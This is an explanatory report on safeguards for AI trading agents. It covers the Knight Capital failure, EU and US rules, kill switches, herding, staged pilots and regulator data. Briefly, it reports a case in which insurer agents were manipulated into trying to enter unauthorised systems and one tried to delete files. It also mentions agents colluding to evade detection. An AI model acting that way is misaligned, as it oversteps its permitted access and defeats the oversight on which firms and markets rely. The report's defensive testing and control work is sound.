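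### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

The SEC's 2013 settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, describes an incomplete software update at Knight. The firm's router, SMARS, split large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders for the exchanges. In late July 2012, Knight installed new router code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would start on 1 August. A technician copied the code to only seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

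The eighth server still had a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when the parent order was full, but Knight moved that counter in 2005 without retesting the function. When orders with the flag reached the eighth server on 1 August, Power Peg kept sending child orders even after the parent orders were full.

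In 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, about 1,500 a second. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. In 37 stocks, its trades made up more than half the volume and the price moved by over 10%.

Knight checked orders before they entered the router and positions after the trades, but it did not compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it. The unwanted positions collected in an account with a $2 million limit. That account was not connected to any control that could block orders. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they passed the limit within the first second.

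The monitoring screen did not display the limits, sent no alerts and fell behind when volume was high. Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 emails about a Power Peg error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Knight had no procedure for disconnecting the router, so the router kept trading while technicians looked for the fault. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers began to malfunction too.

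In an earlier incident, in October 2011, Knight ran a weekend recovery exercise with test data, and one trading desk was still using those data to quote prices on Monday morning. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system but did not ask whether it could stop erroneous orders from other sources.

Knight accepted a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) described the case as the first enforcement action under the Market Access Rule.

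Knight's program was deterministic, so a test of the eighth server would have exposed the fault every time. After an update, a language model can misread an old instruction on only some attempts, so a test can miss the error. A check on outgoing orders is therefore more important for agents than it was for Knight.

### What the law already requires

The Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5) applies to US brokers with access to an exchange, including when customers direct their own trading through the broker. The broker must block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits for each customer or for the firm as a whole. It must also block orders that have an erroneous price or size or appear to be duplicates. The broker must have direct and exclusive control over these financial checks, so it cannot rely on a customer's AI agent to stay within the limits. It must review the checks at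 least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them.

These limits mainly protect against orders that are wrong or that somebody cannot pay for. In Wang and Saxena's simulated crash, 400 investors each sold 300 shares they already owned. Each sale is an ordinary size and uses none of the broker's credit, so a broker could meet the rule's capital limits and still send all the orders that cause the crash.

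The EU's technical standard on algorithmic trading, RTS 6, has applied since 2018 and covers testing in more detail. It requires firms to show before deployment that an algorithm will not behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading. The table shows how well its main requirements and their US equivalents suit an agent that changes with its prompt or model.

| Duty | What the firm must do | Fit with a language-model agent |
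|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limits (US and EU) | Block orders outside set limits; in the EU these include price, value, volume and number of messages | Good, because the software checks the order and not the reasoning |
| Kill functionality (EU) | Be able to cancel any or all unfilled orders at once, and know which algorithm and client sent each | Good, if each agent has its own identifier |
| Separate test environment (EU) | Test the algorithm away from live systems | Good, but a test of one agent can meet the duty and miss the network |
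| Conformance testing (EU) | Check that the system works correctly with the exchange's systems | Limited, because an agent can keep formatting orders correctly while its decisions change |
| Controlled deployment (EU) | Start with preset limits on instruments, orders, positions and venues | Good, if the limits return after a major update |
| Testing before a substantial update (EU) | Retest, and have a designated person approve the change | Poor, unless the firm defines which changes count |
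| Annual review (US and EU) | Reassess the controls | Too slow on its own |

The safest reading is that any change to the model, prompt, tools or reasoning setting is substantial until tests on the broker's regular set of market situations show no difference. RTS 6 also requires firms to record who made and approved each material change, which would help the broker trace a sudden change in behaviour.

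A 2022 EU directive added duties alongside RTS 6 by tying the requirement for resilient trading systems to the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025 and covers dependence on outside technology suppliers. A company that supplies a trading agent's model would probably count as such a supplier. It is less clear whether RTS 6 covers retail customers who bring their own agents, because its duties fall on firms that trade by algorithm or give clients direct access to an exchange.

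### From the agent to the market

The controls below start with a single agent and end with the whole market.

| Control | Network failure it addresses | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Position and loss limits outside the model | Runaway trading by one agent, and part of a crash | Many small sales at once |
| Halt that needs no model call | Runaway orders and selling that feeds on itself | Agents at other brokers |
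| Corroboration of news | Herding on false news | True bad news and price falls |
| Limits on all the broker's agents together | Simultaneous selling | Agents at other brokers |
| Diversity of models | Errors that agents share | News that every model reads alike |
| Market-wide halt | A crash that spreads across brokers | Slow harms, such as collusion |

A position limit has to count orders that have not yet executed, which some of Knight's limits left out. Otherwise an agent with 250 shares and a limit of 300 could send five buy orders for 50 shares each at the same time and end up with 500, just as simultaneous payments can exceed a budget. The software that enforces the limit should also reserve cash for each open order and release it only when the exchange confirms the order is cancelled.

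A loss limit should stop the agent from trading, not sell its position automatically, because automatic sales caused the worst collapses in Wang and Saxena's simulations. But a stopped agent cannot reduce a risky position, so the broker can let the customer sell by hand or let the agent sell slowly under a cap on shares per minute.

For more complex strategies, Hall (2024), an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, suggests in *Monsters in the deep?* that firms can reduce the danger by using deep learning to find trading signals and simpler, more predictable programs to trade on them. A broker could copy this by having the language model choose from a short list of actions, such as "hold" or "sell over an hour", while ordinary code decides the size and timing of each order. This would limit what a planted instruction could achieve, though every agent could still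 choose "sell" at the same time.

### A halt that works when the model does not

Hall argues that trading algorithms need both internal stop limits and human oversight with a kill switch, because training cannot make them fully predictable. The switch belongs in the gateway that all the agents' orders pass through, where it can work even if the model is slow, the supplier is offline or the agent is following an attacker's instructions.

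The order of steps matters:

1. The gateway refuses new orders from the affected agents. If it cancelled open orders first, the agents could replace them.
2. It cancels their open orders at every exchange and waits for confirmation.
3. It compares its own records with the exchanges' to find trades that happened before the cancellations arrived.
4. A person decides what to do with the shares the agents hold.

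The broker needs to decide in advance how to handle stop-loss orders during a halt. These orders can still trigger sales after the agents have stopped, but cancelling them removes protection that a customer may have asked for. The broker could convert them into alerts during the halt, provided customers have agreed to this.

A person should be able to use the kill switch without first finding the cause of the problem. Knight's losses averaged about $10 million a minute, so spending ten minutes discussing the cause would have cost about $100 million. Software should also trigger the switch automatically when an agent's orders no longer match what its customer authorised, or when the number of outgoing orders jumps without a matching rise in requests. The switch stops further orders but does not undo trades. If Knight had stopped after five minutes, it would still have had hundreds of millions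 of dollars of unwanted positions to sell.

The tester can test the switch by triggering it during a simulated crash, with the model supplier disconnected and message traffic at twice its normal peak. The tester can then measure the time until the last order leaves and the number of shares that trade in the meantime. The tester should also try to restart one agent during the halt, to check that the switch blocks new copies from logging in as well as stopping the agents already running.

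### News, volume and shared models

Requiring a second source nearly eliminated the price fall after a false headline in Wang and Saxena's market, but the rule is hard to enforce because an agent can give any reason for a sale. If software blocks sales that cite an unconfirmed report, the agent may cite the falling price instead. The broker can enforce the rule more reliably by holding alarming items back from the news feed until a report with a separate origin confirms them, though agents with web search could still find them elsewhere. The delay also has a cost when the news is true, so the broker might allow small sales immediately and apply the rule only to larger ones.

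A broker could limit its agents' combined sales, whatever their reason for selling. In Wang and Saxena's market, buyers absorb 80 shares a second per dollar of mispricing, so a cap of 160 shares a second would keep the fall near $2. The 400 agents would then take 12.5 minutes to sell their 120,000 shares, instead of about four.

How the broker shares out that capacity affects how the agents behave. If orders are handled first come, first served, each agent has a reason to hurry, as investors do in a run on a fund. If the broker gives every seller an equal share, each of the 400 agents sells 24 shares a minute and gains nothing by arriving a second earlier. If the broker divided the capacity by order size, large holders would have a reason to ask for more than they want to sell. Brokers have a duty to seek good terms for each customer, and slowing an order may conflict with that duty. The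 broker should therefore get customers' agreement to the queue before launch and take legal advice on whether that is enough.

Spreading customers over several models helps less than it might seem. Ross and colleagues' figures imply a correlation of about 0.48 between the errors of different models. Suppose copies of the same model have a correlation of 0.80. If half of a large population uses each of two models, the average correlation between two agents is

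0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.48 = 0.64

With five equally popular models it falls to 0.54, and adding more models never brings it below 0.48. Giving agents different data sources and decision times may help more, because this changes what they know and when they act.

Diversity among AI traders may also decline without anyone intending it. Hall expects money to move to the trading systems that perform best, so rivals lose funding and leave. Once most firms agree on the best design, nobody has a financial reason to pay for a different one. He compares this with the 1990s, when hedge funds and banks hired mathematicians to pursue similar strategies until the Asian and Russian crises ended the boom and nearly destroyed the fund LTCM. Hall concedes that AI traders could be as diverse as people, and describes his view that they will be less diverse as an intuition.

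### The Bank of England's position

The Bank has become more concerned over the past two years. In October 2025 Hall told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets, according to Commons's *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. In March 2026 the Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole UK financial system, asked for further work on agents in payments and markets. It did so because firms increasingly intended to use advanced AI, which could raise the risk quickly, according to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026).

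On 30 June, Sarah Breeden, the deputy governor for financial stability, went further in *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), saying that the Bank's rules were not written with autonomous agents in mind and that people could not realistically approve every action. Seers (2026) describes this as a potential shift after years of the Bank insisting that existing frameworks were sufficient. Breeden also noted that trading firms still mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research.

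Her main concern about trading is that agents may respond in similar ways to the same trigger and make a stressed market more volatile. She asked whether markets need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She raised this as a question to explore and did not propose a rule.

The Bank is studying herding with Germany's Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated market in which language-model agents manage portfolios alongside managers that follow fixed rules. The partners will compare how the two groups interpret information, divide their money between assets and react to constraints. An outline of the project also includes plans to study amplification under stress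 and interventions that could shape the agents' behaviour.

The partners do not sell agents, but their focus on portfolio decisions is suited to studying slow herding, such as many funds buying the same assets over several months. A crash within minutes also depends on order speed and market depth, so the results may not establish whether a trading halt works.

By November, agents under test at several developers had reached real systems. The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) concludes that the risk of agents acting against their developers' and users' intentions will grow as the agents take on more complex tasks, alone and in groups. It calls for robust access controls, monitoring and rigorous testing, including by specialist bodies such as AISI. The committee wants the financial system to contain disruption and recover from it, and does not expect to prevent every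 incident. It also considers the UK's regime for critical technology suppliers only a partial answer to the risks of frontier AI. The broker therefore can't leave control of the agents to the company that supplies the model.

### Stopping the whole market

People who agree on almost everything else about safeguards disagree about Breeden's question. A market-wide halt stops agents from trading at every broker, which no single firm can do. It also gives people time to check a headline and buyers time to find money. In May 2010, a five-second pause in E-mini trading was enough for prices to steady.

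US exchanges already stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. The 7% halt was triggered four times in March 2020, and the index did not go on to fall 13% on any of those days. This is encouraging, but nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without a halt. In the 2010 crash, the index was down 8.58% at its lowest point, so the current 7% threshold would have stopped trading that day.

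Opponents of trading halts worry that some traders will be unable to sell during a halt and that others will rush to sell before it. Suppose a share has fallen from $100 to $94 and trading will stop at $93. An agent thinks there is a one-in-four chance of a halt before its next decision, and that trading would then reopen $3 lower. Ignoring the chance of a rebound, waiting costs an average of 75 cents a share. If selling now costs 12 cents a share, the agent should sell, and its sale pushes the price closer to $93.

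China's experience in January 2016 supports this objection. A new rule stopped trading for 15 minutes if the main index fell 5%, and for the rest of the day if it fell 7%. On 7 January the market hit both thresholds within half an hour of opening, including the 15-minute pause. Regulators suspended the rule after four days of trading. The two thresholds were unusually close together, which probably encouraged people to sell as soon as trading resumed. Investors also had other reasons to sell that week, including a falling currency, so it is unclear how much of the fall the halt caused.

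Most of Wang and Saxena's runs cannot show whether AI agents would rush to sell before a trading halt, because their agents followed fixed probabilities that did not depend on how close a halt was. A tester can check this with matched runs that have no halt, a halt the agents do not know about, or a halt described in their prompts. If the agents sell faster near the halt's threshold only when their prompts describe it, that would be evidence of a rush. The tester can then move the threshold from 7% to 10%. If the faster selling moves with it, the threshold is the likely cause.

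A kill switch that stops only AI agents would let other traders keep buying and selling, but it could remove buyers as well as sellers. If agents provide half of the standing offers to buy, stopping them would make the remaining sales move the price further. Exchanges would also need a reliable label on every agent's order, and customers would have a reason to omit it. The switch also wouldn't stop other automatic sellers, such as leveraged exchange-traded funds, which have to sell after a fall to keep their borrowing in proportion. According to the Bank of England's November record, these funds can amplify falls in share prices, as recent volatility in South Korea showed.

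Exchanges could avoid some of these problems with a gradual limit, which slows agents' sales as prices fall instead of stopping trading at a 7% drop. Agents would then have no single threshold to rush to beat, but they might still sell early to avoid the slower stages. Testers could use the same paired runs to check whether they do.

### Certifying agents

These controls do little to stop traders from keeping their profits high by jointly holding back, because each order looks modest. Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?* reports Hall's warning that trading agents could collude in ways that evade detection. If regulators cannot reliably catch this afterwards, they have a reason to test agents before granting market access. Hall also fears that some agents could learn to profit by making shocks worse. According to the law firm Ashurst, he suggests training agents to respect rules or a constitution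 (a written set of principles).

Experiments partly support certification because they can distinguish between models that behave differently. An examiner could repeat Tran and Yu's experiment, in which only one of nine prompted agents punished forced price cuts, and refuse to certify an agent that enforces high prices in this way.

Whether an agent colludes depends on which other agents it interacts with. Keppo and colleagues' patient agents, for example, kept prices higher against each other than against a conventional learning algorithm. An agent could therefore pass an examination and later collude with a different partner. Examiners would have to test it in several mixtures of agents, and a pass would apply only to those mixtures.

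Certification could also delay updates. If approval takes three months and a supplier updates its model every month, a certified agent is always about three versions behind, and a fix for a newly discovered weakness takes as long to approve as any other change. Firms may respond by choosing from the few models that already have approval. This would make agents more alike and raise the risk of herding, even if it lowered the risk of collusion.

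A narrower certificate could cover the order gateway, with its limits and kill switch, which changes less often than the model. Each model update would then need only a short set of tests, including one for collusion. To certify the gateway, an examiner should feed it a runaway stream of orders and count how many get through. Knight's compliance staff listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The chief executive signed the annual certification in March 2012, less than five months before the loss.

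## Connecting in stages, and deciding when to stop

Knight's chief executive certified the firm's controls once a year. A broker with AI agents needs to decide more often and risk less money each time. The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report from June, suggests supervised experiments in a controlled environment and then a pilot before deployment. The FSB, or Financial Stability Board, coordinates the work of national financial authorities. It leaves the thresholds to each firm, and the broker might choose these:

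| Stage | Evidence needed to enter | Largest loss | Sign that sends the agents back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed sandbox | An independent check finds no way out and no live credentials | No customer money | Any contact with an outside system |
| Shadow mode, 10,000 agents | 300 clean runs of each crash, run and fraud test, with the safeguards on | No orders or payments, though customer data could leak | Fewer than 16 of 20 predictions come true |
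| Pilot, 20 agents for 30 days | At least 16 predictions came true; the kill switch worked with the model disconnected | £2,000 | One order or payment outside the limits, or missing from the logs |
| Wider release, starting with 100 agents | 600 agent-days without an incident; clean sandbox runs at the next size | £50,000 for 100 agents with £500 each; £5 million for 10,000 | As in the pilot, or more agents sell together than the sandbox assumed |

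Checking whether at least 16 of the 20 predictions come true tests the sandbox. If a tester's 90% ranges are accurate and the predictions are independent, fewer than 16 will come true only about 4% of the time.

Shadow mode is the safest stage at which to look for herding, because every customer's agent can take part without moving market prices. If 3,000 agents would have sold the same share within a minute, the tester can replay those orders in the sandbox to see how far the price would fall.

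The pilot's maximum loss is 20 × £100 = £2,000, but only if each account holds no more than £100 and the agent cannot borrow or sell shares it does not own. If a loss limit stops an agent without selling its shares, their value can keep falling. The figures in the table also exclude other investors' losses if the agents push a price down.

How far back the agents go depends on what failed. If an order got past a hard limit, the broker's own software is at fault, so every agent should lose its live credentials and return to the sandbox. If the limits held but the agents behaved unexpectedly, returning them to shadow mode is usually enough. The FSB warns that returning to an earlier version can be difficult or impossible with some AI systems. The broker therefore needs a fallback that works without any model, such as customers placing their own orders.

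The broker should also stop if the agents are safe but no better than what they replace. In one of the FSB's case studies, a large bank built a machine-learning model for its trading business. The new model did not consistently beat the existing one, and its training data did not represent the data it would use in practice. The bank postponed the new model and kept the old one.

### What 600 quiet agent-days show

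A live pilot is necessary because, as the FSB notes, some errors may appear only in a live environment. If 20 agents run for 30 days, or 600 agent-days, without an incident, the 95% bound used earlier puts the incident rate below about 0.5% per agent per day. At that rate, 10,000 agents could still cause 50 incidents a day. Showing that they would cause fewer than one a day takes about 30,000 agent-days without an incident, or more than four years with 20 agents.

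The bound also assumes that failures are independent, but agents that share a model and a news feed tend to fail on the same day. If a bad headline would fool all 20 agents or none, the pilot provides 30 independent observations instead of 600, and the bound rises to 9.5% of days. If such headlines appear once a year on average, the pilot has only about an 8% chance of including one.

Some effects appear only with hundreds of agents, so a small pilot cannot reveal them however long it runs. By the earlier arithmetic, 20 agents in Wang and Saxena's market would lower the price by only about 31 cents. Similarly, if 20 agents all withdraw from the shared cash fund at once, they take out only £2,000.

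A pilot can still show whether agents act together. If all ten agents running on one model sell within seconds of the same headline, the broker should treat this as a warning even if the price doesn't move.

The broker has to define an incident before the pilot starts. Orders blocked by a limit and payments refused by a human reviewer should count, or the pilot will measure the controls instead of the agents. The record must also include failed attempts at the 30-day run, since a team that keeps restarting the count will eventually get 30 days without an incident by luck.

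Human approval works much better in a pilot than after it. The FSB's draft suggests requiring approval for agents' transactions above a certain value, and placing people between agents and payment systems. If each agent makes three approval requests a day, 20 agents need 60 approvals a day and 10,000 agents need 30,000, which would take 500 hours at one minute each. The last part of the pilot should therefore use the approval rules planned for the wider release.

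During the wider release, the broker should watch how many agents hold each share. It can expand from 100 agents to 500 and then 2,000 if the number holding each share stays below a third of that share's calculated limit, or 640 agents in the earlier example. Once any share reaches that threshold, the broker should rerun the crash test before every increase, however small, because crash rates can rise steeply over a narrow range.

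### Changes that require new tests

A clean record applies only to the version of the system that produced it. In its final report, the FSB warns that agents' actions and capabilities can change, especially with new tools or prompts, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026).

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model version or reasoning setting | All of them |
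| New prompt | Price-fixing, reactions to news, and fraud |
| New tool | Isolation, planted instructions and spending limits |
| New data feed | True and false headlines, and how many agents act at once |
| Larger population | Crashes in each share, runs on the fund, and combined payment limits |
| Many agents at other firms using the same model | Crashes and runs, with extra agents that the broker cannot stop |

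The broker may not know about some of these changes. The FSB's draft warns that suppliers may replace the model behind a product without adequate notice, which is another reason to run a small set of market situations every day. Other firms can also adopt the same model while the broker's own system stays unchanged. The broker can ask its supplier how widely financial firms use the model, and retest when the answer changes substantially.

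Changes should go live one at a time where possible. If the broker updates the prompt and the news feed on the same day and more agents then start selling together, the broker won't know which change to reverse.

### What regulators offer

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) runs two services that roughly match the first and third stages. According to the FCA (2026), the Supercharged Sandbox is for firms still exploring and experimenting with AI, while AI Live Testing is for firms with a mature prototype that they want to test in controlled market conditions and launch soon. Participants receive help with evaluation, risk management and monitoring from the FCA and its technical partner, Advai.

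The first group of firms joined AI Live Testing in October 2025. The second group has eight firms, including Barclays, Experian, UBS and Lloyds Banking Group. *FCA chooses next cohort of firms for live AI testing* (Jones, 2026) lists uses such as investment support, credit score insights and the detection of money laundering. Some of the systems are agents, but none of the listed uses involves agents from several firms trading in one market. Testing should finish by the end of 2026, and an evaluation is due in early 2027, according to The Paypers' *FCA selects second cohort for AI live testing programme* (2026). Firms outside the programme can consult the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), which gives examples of good and poor practice from both services.

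The EU's AI Act requires each member state to provide at least one AI regulatory sandbox, alone or with other countries. Unlike a tester's sandbox, this programme can include supervised tests in real-world conditions. The company and the authority agree on a plan, and the authority writes a report at the end. A company that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith avoids fines under the Act but remains liable for damage to others.

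The 2026 amendments gave countries more time to open these sandboxes, which were originally due by August 2026. The European Commission's proposal for the amendments included an EU-level sandbox, mainly for systems whose provider also makes the underlying model. That would not suit a broker that buys its models from other companies. An authority could probably agree on a joint plan with several brokers, but the Act is designed around one provider and its system.

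According to the FSB, Hong Kong's GenAI Sandbox offers banks supervisory guidance, technical support and computing power for their own projects. None of these programmes is set up to test how different firms' agents interact. The closest official work, the BIS's Project Logos, is a research project and does not assess a firm's agents before launch.

### The Financial Stability Board's final guidance

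The FSB's final report, published on 15 October after a consultation that closed in July, contains 12 voluntary practices. Four cover how a firm governs AI, and eight cover managing each system from planning to retirement. One case study shows why firms test agents before giving them access. According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), a large life insurer found during tests that its agents could be manipulated into trying to enter unauthorised systems, and one tried to delete data files.

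The FSB's final version is stricter about agents than its draft was. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the FSB now wants firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. The FSB also removed a suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees", and now warns that agents do not reason like humans. The comparison was a poor guide to testing because a software update can suddenly change how an agent behaves after it has passed an assessment, which doesn't happen with an employee.

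The FSB's draft tells firms to test how agents interact with other agents, before and after deployment. It also warns that firms relying on the same models or data may behave alike and make market stress worse. But its practices are for individual firms, and a broker cannot measure how other brokers' agents will behave.

### Who can see correlation across firms

Suppose five brokers each have 300 agents holding the share whose calculated limit is 1,920 agents. Each broker is well below its threshold of 640, but together they have 1,500 agents, far more than the 960 (half the limit) at which crashes might become common.

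No broker can see this total. An exchange receives orders from all the brokers but usually can't tell which model chose them. A model supplier receives requests from many firms, but it may not know which orders went through, and its contracts may restrict how it uses the data. A market regulator that can demand brokers' records is best placed to combine the information.

The regulator could start with a weekly count of how many agents hold each share, broken down by broker and model. This needs no customer names and would reveal the 1,500 agents. To measure actual herding, the regulator would also need the time, size and direction of each order, the model version, the news feed, and any orders that the broker blocked. It could then check how often agents at different brokers trade in the same direction within a minute, and compare this with people's orders in the same minute, because true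 bad news makes everyone sell.

Regulators do not yet routinely have this information. In 2024 the FSB named market correlations as a risk to the financial system and said that limited data on AI use made such risks hard to monitor, according to Mondo Visione's *FSB Assesses The Financial Stability Implications Of Artificial Intelligence*. Until the data improves, the broker has to record an assumption about other firms' agents. If it assumes that its customers own a fifth of the agents holding a given share, its threshold falls from 640 to 128.

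### The decision record

The FSB's draft recommends documenting a system's approved and prohibited uses, its limitations, its dependencies, its test results and the people responsible for it. A broker deciding whether to expand also needs to state what it could lose and what would make it stop. The record below is an invented example for the step from 20 agents to 100. The broker should not expand until a reviewer who was not involved in the tests has checked every row.

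| Item | Entry | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Connect 100 agents for 30 days, after which approval expires | Count the live credentials |
| System | Exact versions of both models, prompt 14, three tools and one news feed | Compare with the live settings |
| Largest loss | £50,000, with £500 per account and no borrowing or short selling | Inspect balances and permissions |
| Sandbox | No failures in 300 runs of each test with 100 agents; upper bound 1% per test | Rebuild ten runs from the logs |
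| Shadow mode | 17 of 20 predictions came true | Open the dated copy kept outside the team |
| Pilot | No incidents in 600 agent-days; upper bound 0.5% a day if failures are independent, or 9.5% of days if agents fail together | Compare the agents' logs with those of the exchange and the bank |
| Earlier attempts | One, stopped on day 12 after a duplicate payment | Read the incident report and repeat the test that failed |
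| Other firms | Assumes four outside agents for each of the broker's own | Ask the model suppliers, and rerun the crash test with eight |
| Not tested | A share that falls for several days | Look for other gaps |
| Stop at once | Any order or payment outside the limits or missing from the logs; more than half of a share's agents selling within a minute | Trigger each condition in a drill |
| Who can stop | The head of risk or a named deputy, neither of whom works on the product | Call both without warning |
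| Way back | Block new orders, cancel open ones and let customers act by hand | Time a drill with the model disconnected |
| Retest | After any change in the table of triggers | Compare the change log with the test dates |
| Objections | The fraud team wanted 50 agents; the head of risk approved 100 because the cap on new payees stays the same | Ask the fraud team whether this is accurate |
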